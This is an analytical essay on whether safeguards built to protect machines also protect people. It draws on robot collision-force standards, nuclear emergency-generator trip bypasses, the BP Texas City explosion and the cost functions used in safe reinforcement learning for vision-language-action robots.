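Haddadin and colleagues then tested three industrial arms weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms. Certified crash tests cost up to 1,000 euros per impact, according to a related paper by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, so the team used a simple replica of the dummy's head. Above a certain mass, a heavier robot hardly increased the injury score. Haddadin and colleagues compare being hit by an enormous robot to running into a rigid wall at the same speed, where a heavier wall would make no difference. Even when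 the largest arm struck at 3.7 metres per second, the chance of a serious head injury was 3.6 per cent by the car industry's measure. However, that measure is based on acceleration and predicts broken bones poorly. On pessimistic assumptions, a heavy robot could fracture most bones of the face at between 0.5 and 1 metre per second.

People are in much greater danger when a robot traps them against something. The team simulated a blow at 2 metres per second to the upper jaw of someone whose head could not move. The LWRIII exerted 1.2 kilonewtons and the largest industrial arm 23.6 kilonewtons, and both would have broken the jaw. Even a light, slow arm can crush a trapped head as it straightens, because its leverage increases enormously when it is almost fully extended.

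Contact detection helps in a slow squeeze because the arm has time to react. The researchers took 660 newtons as the force that breaks the upper jaw. They calculated that a rigid arm without detection could reach that force if it met the jaw anywhere in about the last 27 centimetres before full stretch. A detection threshold of 10 per cent of the maximum joint torque cut this distance to about 2 centimetres. In a fuller simulation with a threshold of 2 per cent, the arm reversed before it could break the bone.

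The 2006 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218 let people work with a robot if its tool moved no faster than 0.25 metres per second, its power stayed below 80 watts, or its force stayed below 150 newtons. Haddadin and colleagues objected that these limits did not come from biomechanical analysis. They considered the limits far too strict for blunt impacts, though possibly not strict enough for some sharp tools, and called for limits that depended on the kind of contact.

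### From pain to a speed limit

In 2016 ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with separate limits for different parts of the body. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) trace the limits partly to a project at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 areas of the body in 100 healthy adults to find when the pressure became painful. For contact lasting less than half a second, the specification allows twice as much force as for longer contact, except on the skull, forehead and face. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot installations, includes the limits unchanged.

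To turn a force into a speed, the specification treats the robot and the person as two masses with a spring between them, the spring being the person's flesh. As they collide, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. The spring has by then absorbed an energy of ½*μv*², where *v* is the speed of the robot before contact and *μ* combines the two masses:

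1/*μ* = 1/*m*(person) + 1/*m*(robot)

A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within the limit:

*v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 gives a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a force limit of 140 newtons, or 280 for a brief blow. The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with a 5-kilogram load and 20 kilograms of moving parts has an effective mass of 15 kilograms. This gives a combined mass *μ* of 10.9 kilograms and a top speed of about 0.54 metres per second. As a check on the constants, the same calculation for an arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms gives 0.80 metres per second, fairly close to the 0.88 implied by Zanella and colleagues' results.

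Now suppose that the engineers want to protect only the gearbox, and that it can bear 1,000 newtons, a number chosen for illustration. The formula then allows 1.9 metres per second, three and a half times the speed allowed for the chest. Even with the same sensors and model, the arm would hit the chest at that speed with more than three times the permitted force. If the gearbox could bear only 200 newtons, the engineers would have to limit the arm to 0.38 metres per second to protect the gearbox, and that limit would also protect the chest.

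That accidental protection would not extend to every part of the body. For a light research arm, the Franka Emika Panda, Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.15 metres per second if it might hit someone's face, or 0.10 if it might also trap the head. Both are below the 0.25 that Haddadin and colleagues thought too strict. Haddadin's team used crash tests to look for injury, while Zanella's team used ISO/TS 15066, which bases its limits on the onset of pain.

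The formula limits speed before contact and has no term for how quickly the robot detects a collision. This fits the crash-test finding that no detector can soften a hard blow in time. The limit must be stricter when a person is trapped, because they cannot move with the blow. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating a trapped person as infinitely heavy, which makes *μ* equal to the robot's mass alone. With the 140-newton limit for sustained contact, the 15-kilogram arm could then approach a chest at no more than 0.23 metres per second. They think the specification's method, which lowers the force limit but leaves the masses unchanged, may underestimate the risk.

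These body values may still change. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, worked with accident insurers on new stiffness values to go with new force limits. It warned that tests combining the new limits with the old stiffness values would give incorrect results and could seriously endanger workers.

### Proving that the arm will stop

Even a well-chosen threshold protects nobody if a sensor has failed unnoticed. KUKA's manual describes collision detection among the robot's ordinary settings, separately from the safety functions and the safety controller. FANUC's collaborative robots, which are arms designed to work beside people, have a different kind of function that stops the arm when an outside force exceeds a limit. An accredited body has certified this function to Category 3 and Performance Level d of ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls.

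Category 3 means that no single fault may disable the safety function. Designers usually achieve this with two channels that check each other, either of which can stop the machine. Performance Level d requires an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous operation. A company that only wants to protect its grippers doesn't need to prove that its robot arm meets these requirements, because it can weigh the occasional failure against the price of a new gripper.

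People also must not be able to weaken the safeguard casually. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, says in its guidance that users must not be able to deselect or change safety limits in a way that creates a hazard. By contrast, a programmer can change the sensitivity of ABB's equipment detector, or switch it off, from within the robot's program.

Finally, someone has to test the installation. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* describes how to measure whether the force and pressure of an impact stay within limits such as those of ISO/TS 15066. The test has to include the tool as well as the arm, because a narrow tool concentrates the same force on a smaller area of skin. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 therefore applies the term "collaborative" only to a particular application, not to a robot by itself. Mitsubishi Electric's *RV-5AS-D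 Standard Specifications Manual* cautions that a collaborative robot's safety functions do not guarantee that it won't injure anyone, and makes installers and users responsible for choosing and setting those functions correctly.

ABB sells safeguards for both purposes. Since 2008 it has offered SafeMove, which it describes as safety-certified monitoring of a robot's movement and speed. For its CRB 15000 collaborative arm, ABB advises customers to restrict the robot's movement wherever it might trap someone. Where the work makes that risk unavoidable, ABB advises them to set up a zone in which another safety function limits the contact force. Experience with collision detection may well have helped ABB's engineers, but the company still needed separate functions to protect people.

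### How much the existing sensors saved

Engineers could reuse the sensing that protected machines to protect people, but they had to add limits based on the human body and proof that the safeguard would work. A defender of the original argument can reply that the sensing made the human safeguard practical. A controller needs measurements of positions, speeds and torques to move an arm well, and engineers can start from the same measurements to detect contact with a person. DLR's detector, for example, used only the robot's built-in sensors. The alternative might be to cover the whole arm in a touch-sensitive skin or keep people behind a fence.

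Some evidence supports this reply. ABB presents its equipment detector as more reliable and cheaper to run than mechanical collision sensors, because it has no moving parts and needs no cabling. Mitsubishi Electric's earlier detector protected grippers and workpieces. The company also advertises a collaborative arm that can work without a fence and uses torque monitoring as a safety function under ISO/TS 15066 (Mitsubishi Electric, 2022). The same company therefore used the method first to protect equipment and then to protect people, as the idea of transferred skill predicts.

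DLR's arm is weaker evidence because its designers intended it, including its torque sensors, for contact with people from the start. ABB's comparison also leaves out the cost of a second channel, certification and tests against human limits. Companies have a reason to pay for these when they want people and robots to share a workspace, and safety standards and accident insurers specify what such a workspace requires. A factory that fences off its robots can keep using the simpler detector to protect its equipment.

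## Emergency generators and a refinery

Robot makers could add a separate function to protect people and leave an arm's equipment detector on, but engineers at nuclear plants sometimes protect people by turning off a machine's own protection. The nuclear and oil industries spent decades keeping expensive machinery intact before anyone built an AI agent, so their history helps test the prediction that such work teaches developers to protect everyone else.

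A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and electric pumps must remove that heat. The pumps normally draw power from the grid. If the grid fails, most plants rely on large diesel generators, which must start automatically, bring heavy motors up to speed one after another and, in a long outage, run for up to a month.

These engines have sensors that shut them down before they damage themselves, which engineers call a trip. Low oil pressure causes a trip because an engine without oil soon seizes. Overheated cooling water and strong vibration also cause trips, since both can be early signs of a breakdown. This suits the owner of an ordinary generator, because a false alarm means an hour or so without power, while a missed fault may ruin the engine. But in a nuclear accident, a trip caused by a false alarm can stop the cooling of the reactor.

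### Which trips to bypass

In the fourth revision of Regulatory Guide 1.9, *Application and Testing of Safety-Related Diesel Generators in Nuclear Power Plants* (2007), US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff recommend that two of these trips stay active in an emergency. The overspeed trip stops an engine that runs too fast, for example because its speed control has failed, and is usually set at 115 per cent of normal speed. The differential trip stops the generator if the current differs between the two ends of its windings, which means current is escaping through a fault inside the machine. Either problem could wreck the generator almost immediately, and a wrecked generator can't cool a reactor, so these two trips protect both the owner's equipment and the public.

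The NRC staff thought that the other trips could stop a generator when the plant needed it, and noted that faulty trip circuits had often stopped engines for no reason. Plants therefore bypass most of these trips during an emergency. The sensors keep working and sound an alarm in the control room, where an operator decides what to do. The trips stay on in most routine tests because stopping the generator then harms nobody.

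The obvious justification is that a ruined generator costs its owner money, while lost cooling endangers the public. But a generator that destroys itself during an accident also cuts off cooling. An NRC memo raised this concern in 1984. In *Issue 110*, NRC staff examined it and considered leaving every trip active and relying on operators to restart whatever stopped.

The staff estimated the chance of damage to the reactor core each time the emergency systems start. With most trips bypassed, it was 1.4 in 10,000. If leaving all the trips active made emergency equipment stop twice as often, the chance rose to 1.9 in 10,000, and if it made equipment stop five times as often, to 3.4 in 10,000. The staff chose these multiples only to show the direction of the effect and believed the real increase would be much smaller. Their calculation also left out the possibility that an early stop would prevent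 a longer breakdown later.

The staff nevertheless dropped the proposal, mainly because false trips outnumbered genuine ones and distracted operators from the accident. Timing also mattered, because a trip that saves the engine for later use cuts power early in the accident. A short loss of cooling in the first minutes, while conditions in the reactor are changing quickly, is likely to be more serious than a longer one after the accident has stabilised and more people and equipment have arrived.

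The NRC also wants at least two measurements to agree before either of the remaining trips stops the engine. On a collaborative robot arm, by contrast, either of two safety channels can usually stop the machine, because stopping is the safe outcome. If two independent sensors each have a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm during an emergency, the chance of a needless stop is almost 2 per cent when either sensor can stop the engine and 0.01 per cent when both must agree. But requiring agreement means that one dead sensor can prevent the engine from stopping when there is a real fault.

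Plants may similarly bypass the switch that stops a valve motor from overheating, because the motor runs only now and then.

The NRC's *List of NPPs* shows that practice varies between plants. Comanche Peak in Texas keeps only the overspeed and differential trips in an emergency and bypasses 18 others. Farley and Hatch also keep the low-oil-pressure trip, and Callaway keeps that and the high-water-temperature trip. The first unit at Arkansas Nuclear One bypasses none. Low oil pressure is a hard case because the engine can seize before anyone reaches it. An NRC training manual lists the oil-pressure trip among those that a typical plant never bypasses.

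The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, took the opposite view in comments to the NRC. It wanted plants to bypass every automatic protection except those for overspeed and differential current, partly because operators are not normally beside the engine when an accident begins. The industry had reason to ask for less protection of its own engines, since a company that loses its reactor core loses far more than a generator.

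The advice has changed little since then. NRC staff repeated the case against false trips in a draft revision, *Application and Testing of Onsite Emergency Alternating Current Power Sources* (2021). They later replaced that draft with another, which they opened for comment in June 2026 through the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026).

Engineers could choose which trips to bypass only because they knew how each fault damages an engine and how quickly. To that extent, their experience protecting engines helped them protect the public. But nobody can learn how fast a reactor heats up without cooling by studying a diesel engine. The NRC staff needed a model of the whole plant to discover that a sensible precaution for the engine could make an accident worse.

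### Thirty-six minutes without cooling

On 20 March 1990, a truck at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia backed into a support for a power line and cut off the supply to one reactor's cooling pumps. That reactor had been out of service for refuelling for about four weeks, and one of its two emergency generators had been taken apart for maintenance. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-25* (1990), the other generator started but shut itself down after 80 seconds. Operators restarted it about 18 minutes later, and it ran for 70 seconds. Thirty-six minutes after the power loss, they used a manual emergency start, which bypassed most of the automatic shutdowns, and it kept running. By then the reactor's cooling water had warmed from 32 to 58 degrees Celsius.

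The plant had a bypass for emergencies, but its control system did not treat the loss of the grid as one. The NRC's *Diesel Generator Failure Review and Analysis* explains that a start after a power cut counted as a normal start, so every engine trip stayed active. The engine also had a lock against repeated restarts. After each shutdown, the equipment that reconnects the pumps kept sending a start signal, which kept the normal starting circuit locked. The investigators considered the lock reasonable because it could prevent further engine damage, but it also meant that the ordinary start button would not work while the reactor had no cooling.

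Bypassing the trips probably did not restore the cooling. A later NRC notice gives the probable cause of the shutdowns as a false signal of high water temperature, and the emergency start overrode the lock but did not bypass the high-temperature trip.

The plant's owner, Georgia Power, then installed a bypass for the temperature trip, and the NRC amended the plant's licences to allow the bypass on unplanned starts. A local group, Georgians Against Nuclear Energy (1990), objected that the company could not guarantee that an operator would do what the trip had done automatically. The NRC dismissed the challenge, but the worry was reasonable, because engines do sometimes overheat. In an earlier incident at the Palisades plant, staff cut off power to the only working cooling-water pump. The one available generator overheated, someone had to shut it down by hand, and cooling of the stored fuel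 stopped.

Better maintenance might have prevented the problem at Vogtle. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous* reports that the temperature sensor had failed 69 times in the previous five years without anyone fixing or replacing it. The industry had also opposed an NRC rule requiring plants to be able to cope with a complete loss of power, arguing that the grid and the emergency generators were extremely unlikely to fail together. The companies had a strong interest in avoiding a meltdown, but the regulator still had to make them prepare for a power loss that could cause one.

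### Falling injury rates at Texas City

An explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's (CSB) investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Liquid had overfilled a blowdown drum, a vessel that catches material released from over-pressurized equipment. The CSB (2025) describes the liquid shooting out of the drum's stack like a geyser and exploding.

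BP had been getting better at personal safety, which means preventing injuries to individual workers, such as falls from ladders. Another kind, process safety, means keeping dangerous materials inside pipes and tanks so that they don't leak, burn or explode. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, told reporters that BP judged its safety record by the number of people injured in slips, falls and vehicle accidents (*CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, Oil & Gas Journal).

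On the CSB's recommendation, BP set up and paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel examined all five of BP's US refineries and found that injury rates had improved. Izundu's news report quotes the panel's central criticism, that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" this improvement as a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel found serious deficiencies at all five sites, so the error was not limited to Texas City.

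Managers can learn from a count of minor injuries because such injuries are common. If a site goes from 200 injuries a year to 150, the improvement is probably real. Explosions are too rare for this. A refinery with a 1 per cent chance of a major explosion each year has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. If neglect triples the yearly risk, that chance is still 74 per cent. A decade without an explosion is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is low, and the injury rate doesn't help, because most minor injuries have different causes from explosions.

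The remedies also differ. A handrail prevents falls on a staircase but has no effect on the level of liquid in a drum. A company can cut spending on maintenance and training without an immediate rise in sprained ankles. According to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, executives issued a "challenge" to cut the 2005 budget by 25 per cent. The CSB found that earlier cuts had left fewer operators and less training, and that concern about cost had blocked attempts to replace the 1950s blowdown drum. Meanwhile, the improving injury rate reassured BP's executives.

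BP had the results of process safety audits, but Merritt said in a speech that executives and the board either never received them or failed to act on them (Claims Journal, 2007). The CSB found that managers at the refinery did not encourage people to report bad news and often failed to investigate incidents properly. It also found that BP's management measured and rewarded personal safety instead of process safety, according to a summary in Understanding Society's *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019). People rewarded for reducing injuries have little reason to spend time on an old drum.

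The federal workplace regulator, OSHA, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. Although Texas City had a history of fatal accidents, OSHA carried out only one planned inspection of process safety there, in 1998. An outside inspector who uses the same measure as the company will probably miss the same problems.

Both kinds of safety in this case protect people at the site, so it does not directly compare protecting a machine with protecting the public. If anything, that makes it stronger evidence against the idea that skill at one kind of safety transfers to another. The two tasks were more alike than protecting a gripper and protecting a bystander, and BP was responsible for both at the same refinery. BP also owned the plant that blew up, so it had a financial reason to prevent the explosion.

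BP's skill at choosing a measure, rewarding managers for improving it and bringing the numbers down might still have been useful for process safety. After the explosion, the CSB recommended much the same approach, with new indicators of process safety, better incident reporting and a board member who understood the subject. Managers could use a method they already knew, but they first had to decide that process safety needed separate attention.

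### When one owner's accident threatens the rest

The American nuclear industry offers better evidence that self-interest can protect the public. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that owned the country's other reactors responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund and which inspects their plants.

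One reason was insurance. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners share the cost of compensation if the damages from an accident exceed the responsible company's insurance. Devanney, a blogger scornful of the NRC, argues that Three Mile Island made the owners realise they were in effect insuring one another. INPO then sent experienced plant operators to inspect every US plant. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney thinks it would be nearly impossible for a plant to get insurance without it.

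This arrangement turns part of an externality into a cost for people who can help reduce the risk. A careless company may underestimate the danger of its own reactor, but its competitors would have to help pay for an accident, and their staff can recognize a badly run plant. No comparable law made other oil companies pay for an explosion at BP's refinery. The protection is incomplete because Price-Anderson also caps what the industry must pay, and others would bear the rest of the cost of a very large accident.

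In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, Rees presents the result as a surprising success for self-regulation and describes INPO as a powerful force for change. But he also considers the industry's safety practices before the accident appalling. This counts against the idea that AI developers will learn enough in time. Nuclear companies' reactors worked well enough to sell electricity, but it took a partial meltdown to make the companies change how they ran them.

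The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives the industry less credit. It traces nuclear safety culture to the protesters who opposed plants such as Diablo Canyon and Seabrook and learned enough engineering to identify each plant's faults. It also credits the stricter regulation that followed the accident, and argues that safety culture weakened after Congress turned against that regulation in the 1990s. INPO's effect is hard to separate from the regulator's, since both changed in response to the same accident.

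The regulator's record is in dispute too. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, investigated the NRC for two years and concluded in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* that for nearly two decades the NRC had let significant safety problems persist for years before plants fixed them, if they ever did. If that is right, the NRC deserves less credit for any improvement, but the owners were also leaving serious problems unrepaired while INPO was inspecting them. For example, in 1990, more than ten years after Three Mile Island, the Vogtle plant was still relying on a temperature sensor that had failed dozens of times, even though INPO had made recommendations about a related fault in the equipment that reconnects pumps to a restarted generator.

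## Constrained reinforcement learning and whose damage counts

At Texas City, BP's managers judged safety by counting injuries, which left out the danger of an explosion. Engineers who train a robot by reinforcement learning must also choose, before training begins, which events count as harm. Training discourages the events on their list and may do nothing about others. It is therefore fairly easy to check whom a safeguard protects by reading the list.

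A common way to give a robot both a task and limits on harm is a constrained Markov decision process. Alongside the reward, it has one or more cost functions, rules that say which events count as harm and how much. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out the standard problem, which in slightly simplified notation is:

maximise *R*(*π*), subject to *C*ᵢ(*π*) ≤ *d*ᵢ for every cost *i*

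Here *π* is the robot's policy, *R*(*π*) is its average total reward, *C*ᵢ(*π*) is the average total of cost *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the limit on that cost. Later rewards and costs usually count for less. A cost can represent an injury, a worn gearbox or a drained battery, and the mathematics is the same for each.

Kushwaha and colleagues credit the framework to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman, who showed how to find exact solutions when there are few possible situations and the robot's designers know how each action changes them. Those conditions rarely hold for modern robots. In 2017 Joshua Achiam and colleagues published constrained policy optimisation, which trains a neural network in small steps, each meant to raise the reward without breaking a limit. Two years later OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated courses in which robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazard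 zones, vases and moving objects. In OpenAI's tests, robots trained with an older, simpler method that penalises harm stayed within the limits more reliably than those trained with constrained policy optimisation.

### A delivery robot with two limits

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. Route A earns 10 per trip, but on 20 per cent of trips the robot knocks into a bystander. Route B earns 6 and damages the robot on 1 per cent of trips. Staying put earns nothing and harms nobody. The table gives the best policy under four sets of limits.

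| Limits | Route A | Route B | Stays put | Average earnings | Bystanders hit per 1,000 trips | Robots damaged per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot damage 0.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 | 200 | 0 |
| Robot damage 0.5%, bystanders 2% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| Robot damage 1%, bystanders 2% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 6.4 | 20 | 9 |
| Robot damage 0.5%, bystanders 6.8% | 34% | 50% | 16% | 6.4 | 68 | 5 |

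With only the self-protective limit, the robot always takes route A. It meets that limit, but it hits a bystander on every fifth trip. Adding a limit to protect bystanders cuts collisions by 90 per cent, but the robot then refuses 40 per cent of its deliveries.

An owner who finds 4 per trip too little can get back to 6.4 by accepting either four more damaged robots or 48 more injured or frightened bystanders in every 1,000 trips. The algorithm does not determine which limit the owner should relax. The owner pays for damaged robots, so relaxing the bystanders' limit is cheaper unless the law makes the owner pay for harm to them too.

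These limits apply to averages, so a bystander on route A still has a one in five chance of a collision whenever the robot goes that way, however seldom it does. The best policy also has to choose between routes at random, because always taking route A would break the bystander limit and always taking route B would earn less than is possible within the limits. Altman proved that random choice can be necessary when a policy has limits to meet.

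Some limits have to hold at every moment. Kushwaha and colleagues give two examples with the same mathematical form. A robot's motors must never exceed their maximum torque, because doing so even once can ruin them, and a self-driving car must never come closer to an obstacle than a set distance. A team that has learned to enforce the torque limit could use some of what it learned to enforce the distance limit, but it would still need sensors to measure the distance and evidence about how large it should be.

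### Putting a price on harm

The simpler method from the Safety Gym tests is the Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It turns each limit into a price *λ*, which training subtracts from the reward whenever the harm occurs:

adjusted reward = reward − *λ* × cost

After each round of training, the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit and changes the price:

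new *λ* = old *λ* + *α* × (average cost − limit)

The penalty weight rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while the robot is under it, but never below zero. The number *α* sets how fast the weight changes.

With a 2 per cent limit for bystanders, a 1 per cent limit for damage and *α* set at 100, the delivery robot first takes route A, because the penalty for hitting a bystander starts at zero. Its collision rate of 20 per cent is 18 points over the limit, so the penalty rises by 18. Route A is now worth 10 − 0.2 × 18 = 6.4, still more than route B. After another round the penalty is 36, route A is worth only 2.8, and the robot switches to route B. The penalty then falls by 2 a round until it drops below 20 and route A is better again. One round on route A raises the penalty as much as nine rounds on route B lower it, so in the long run the robot takes route A 10 per cent of the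 time, as in the table.

The robot hits many people while the penalty is still rising, which is one reason to train in simulation. If the engineers fixed the penalty in advance, the robot would not learn the best mix of routes. It would always take route A if the penalty were below 20, and always route B if it were above 20.

These prices measure how much reward the owner loses because of each limit, not how badly anyone is hurt. With the stricter 0.5 per cent limit on damage, the price settles at 600 for a damaged robot and 50 for a collision with a bystander. Allowing one more damaged robot would let the owner replace 100 refusals with trips on route B, which earn 600 in total. Allowing one more collision would permit only five extra trips on route A, which earn 50 in total.

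### Checking for a way out

Another approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, comes from control theory and asks whether the robot can still avoid harm from where it is now. Designers first define a safety margin ℓ, which is positive in a safe state and negative once harm has occurred. The value of a state *s* is then

*V*(*s*) = max over policies of [min over time of ℓ]

The formula computes the worst margin the robot would ever reach under each policy, then selects the policy where that margin is best. If *V* is negative, every possible continuation ends in harm.

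For example, a robot moving at 3 metres per second that can slow by 1.5 metres per second every second needs 3 metres to stop. If it is 4 metres from a wall at the end of a corridor, it can stop with 1 metre to spare, so *V* is 1. At 2 metres its current margin is still positive, but *V* is negative because it can no longer stop in time. A cost that counts only collisions would stay at zero until the impact.

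A robot can learn this value by trial and error. The safety of an action is the smaller of two numbers, the margin now and the safety of the best action available next:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = min{ ℓ(*s*), best *Q* in the next state }

Repeating this calculation carries a warning backwards from each collision to the moments when the robot could still have avoided it.

The designers still have to choose the margin. If they allow no risk of the damage it covers, a margin that covers only the delivery robot makes it always take route A, and one that covers only bystanders makes it always take route B. A margin that covers both rules out both routes, so the robot makes no deliveries.

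### Robots that follow written instructions

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied both methods to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot to search rooms for an object, pick it up or fetch it. They used the Lagrangian method, with a cost of 1 for each violation, and drew on 150,000 computer-generated interiors.

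The SafeVLA paper compares its method with FLaRe, a training method that rewards only success at the task. When the robot searched for an object, the average cost per attempt was 12.4 with FLaRe and 1.9 with SafeVLA, while the success rate rose from 82 to 87 per cent. Across all three tasks, the total cost was 84 per cent lower with SafeVLA. Subtracting a fixed penalty from FLaRe's reward worked less well than SafeVLA, with a cost of 4.8 and a success rate of 75 per cent in the search task.

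*SafeDojo* (June 2026) has the robot arm practice in a learned video simulator, which predicts the next camera frames from the arm's planned movements. One small network uses the frames to assess whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the chance that the arm will touch an obstacle. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the collision penalty, rises when the average estimated chance over the 16 riskiest moments exceeds 0.2. All the collision examples came from simulation, so no real arm had to crash.

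The SafeDojo team tested its arm on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks with household objects in the way. The arm finished 53 per cent of tasks without touching an obstacle, compared with 45 per cent for a version trained by SafeVLA's method. When the obstacles were in positions that neither version had encountered in training, both finished about 50 per cent. On real arms, SafeDojo completed 70 per cent of attempts at five tasks without a collision, although the team advises caution because it ran few trials.

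*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, September 2026) replaces the constant trade-off between reward and cost with a switch based on reachability. A network learns to estimate *Q*. When it predicts that the robot can stay safe, training optimizes only for the task, and when it predicts harm, training optimizes only for returning to safety. The paper compares this method with SafeVLA in five simulated settings, including a simple car, a small wheeled robot, a household robot and a robot arm.

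They report that ShieldVLA cut the cumulative safety cost by 57 per cent on average, but the reductions in the five settings range from 21 to 74 per cent and average about 47. The success rate, meaning the share of attempts in which the robot reached its goal without a single violation, rose from 0.37 to 0.50.

A further test on the wheeled robot separates the effect of the switch from that of the safety estimate. SafeVLA had a safety cost of 14.6 and a success rate of 0.34. Using ShieldVLA's safety estimate with an ordinary Lagrangian penalty reduced the cost to 7.8 but left success nearly unchanged at 0.33. Adding the switch reduced the cost to 6.9 and raised success to 0.54. Most of the safety gain therefore came from the better safety estimate, while the switch mainly kept caution from interfering with the task.

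Safety and success improved together in all three projects, as expected from the argument about useful machines. This is probably because collisions hinder these robots' own tasks. SafeDojo explains that a shortcut through an obstacle can block the arm, loosen its grip or push the target away. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the robots trained with FLaRe also failed more often on attempts with more violations. The same pressure towards safety doesn't apply to the delivery robot, because knocking into a bystander doesn't hinder its delivery.

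### Whom the costs protect

Zhang and colleagues open their paper with the risk of harm to the environment, the robot and humans. The SafeDojo team mentions failed tasks, damaged hardware and disruption to the surroundings. The costs cover a narrower range of harm than Zhang and colleagues describe in their introduction.

| Project | What adds to the cost | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
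| SafeVLA | Corners: getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight space | The robot and its task |
| SafeVLA | Blind spots: hitting something the robot saw earlier but can't see now | The robot and whatever it hits |
| SafeVLA | Fragile collections: damaging delicate things near the target | The owner of those things |
| SafeVLA | Critical points: knocking down a badly balanced object, such as a knife on a table edge | Its owner and anyone within reach of the fall |
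| SafeVLA | Dangerous equipment: touching a hot stove or exposed wiring | The robot, the home and the people in it |
| SafeDojo | Touching an obstacle | The arm, its task and the obstacle |
| ShieldVLA | Proximity, heading and contact: being near, moving towards or touching an obstacle | The robot and the obstacle |
| ShieldVLA | Occlusion: an obstacle that may be partly out of view | The robot and the obstacle |
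| ShieldVLA | Clearance: too little room to manoeuvre | The robot and its task |

No item refers to a person. Two of SafeVLA's items could still protect people, since falling knives and hot stoves are dangerous to everyone in a home. But these two made up very little of the total cost. Corners and blind spots accounted for 96 per cent of it with FLaRe, so a robot could achieve almost all of the improvement by bumping into fewer walls and pieces of furniture.

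Contact with dangerous equipment, one of the five costs in the breakdown, rose from 0.020 per attempt with FLaRe to 0.065 with SafeVLA, while the total fell from 12.0 to 1.8. The numbers are small and the rise may be due to chance. However, the training would not have corrected a real rise, because it compares only the sum of the five costs with a limit. Zhang and colleagues' formula allows a separate limit for each cost, which would prevent a large drop in wall collisions from offsetting an increase in burns.

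ShieldVLA's items come from a set of questions that Tayal and Nambi call a rubric. An existing vision-language model, which interprets images and text, scores each frame from the robot's camera between 0 and 1 on every question. The researchers weight proximity and contact at 5, heading at 4, clearance at 3 and occlusion at 2, then add up the weighted scores. They use this default rubric for the car and the wheeled robot. For the household robot they adapt SafeVLA's list, and for the arm they ask about the one cylinder on its table.

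Suppose the wheeled robot is heading straight for something close by that blocks one side of its path. Scores of 0.6 for proximity, 1 for heading, 0.3 for contact, 0 for occlusion and 0.3 for clearance give a danger of 9.4 out of 19. The calculation is the same whether the obstacle is a wall or a toddler. The vision-language model could presumably recognise the toddler, but the rubric does not require it to. A wall might score higher, because the model scores proximity by how much of the image the obstacle fills, and a toddler fills less of it than a wall at the same distance.

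Tayal and Nambi also used a larger model to look for gaps in the rubric. It compared pairs of images in which the rubric had rated an unsafe frame as safer than a safe one, and suggested questions that would have separated them. For the wheeled robot, the questions were about how close the obstacle's edge was and how far the obstacle overlapped the robot's position. For the household robot, they were about blocked paths and the distance to the nearest obstacle. All of these measure the same danger in more detail. The procedure can correct poor measurements of harms that the researchers have already labelled unsafe, but it can't identify victims whom the labels leave out.

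A good reply to all this is that avoiding obstacles protects both the robot and the people around it, as padding on a humanoid does, because a robot that never touches anything never touches a person. This protection is weaker when a person moves, when the robot can't avoid touching something, and above all when the designers decide how many collisions to allow.

Zhang and colleagues set their limit at 20 per cent of FLaRe's violations, or about 2.3 per search. They explain that this is common practice and avoids an arbitrary number. The limit may be sensible for scuffed skirting boards, but it would be unacceptable for collisions with a child. The standards for robot arms base their limits on measurements of when pressure hurts people, whereas SafeVLA's limit is based on the behaviour of an earlier robot. If that robot had committed twice as many violations, the limit would have been twice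 as high.

The training environment matters as much as the limit. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same robot in plain single rooms without the special hazards, using the same cost function and method, its cost in the normal test was 5.0 instead of 1.9. A robot that never encountered a person in training might be similarly unprepared for one, even if its designers had put people on the list.

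Zhang and colleagues tested whether the robot had learned to avoid harm outside the five categories used in training. They had GPT-4 examine recordings of unsafe behaviour and suggest new categories, and chose five: contact with electrical appliances, pointless movement, getting stuck in doorways, knocking objects over and hitting walls. The total cost in these categories was 0.5 with SafeVLA and 11.1 with FLaRe. But 95 to 100 per cent of the violations in each new category also counted under the original five, so the test mostly measured the same events under different names.

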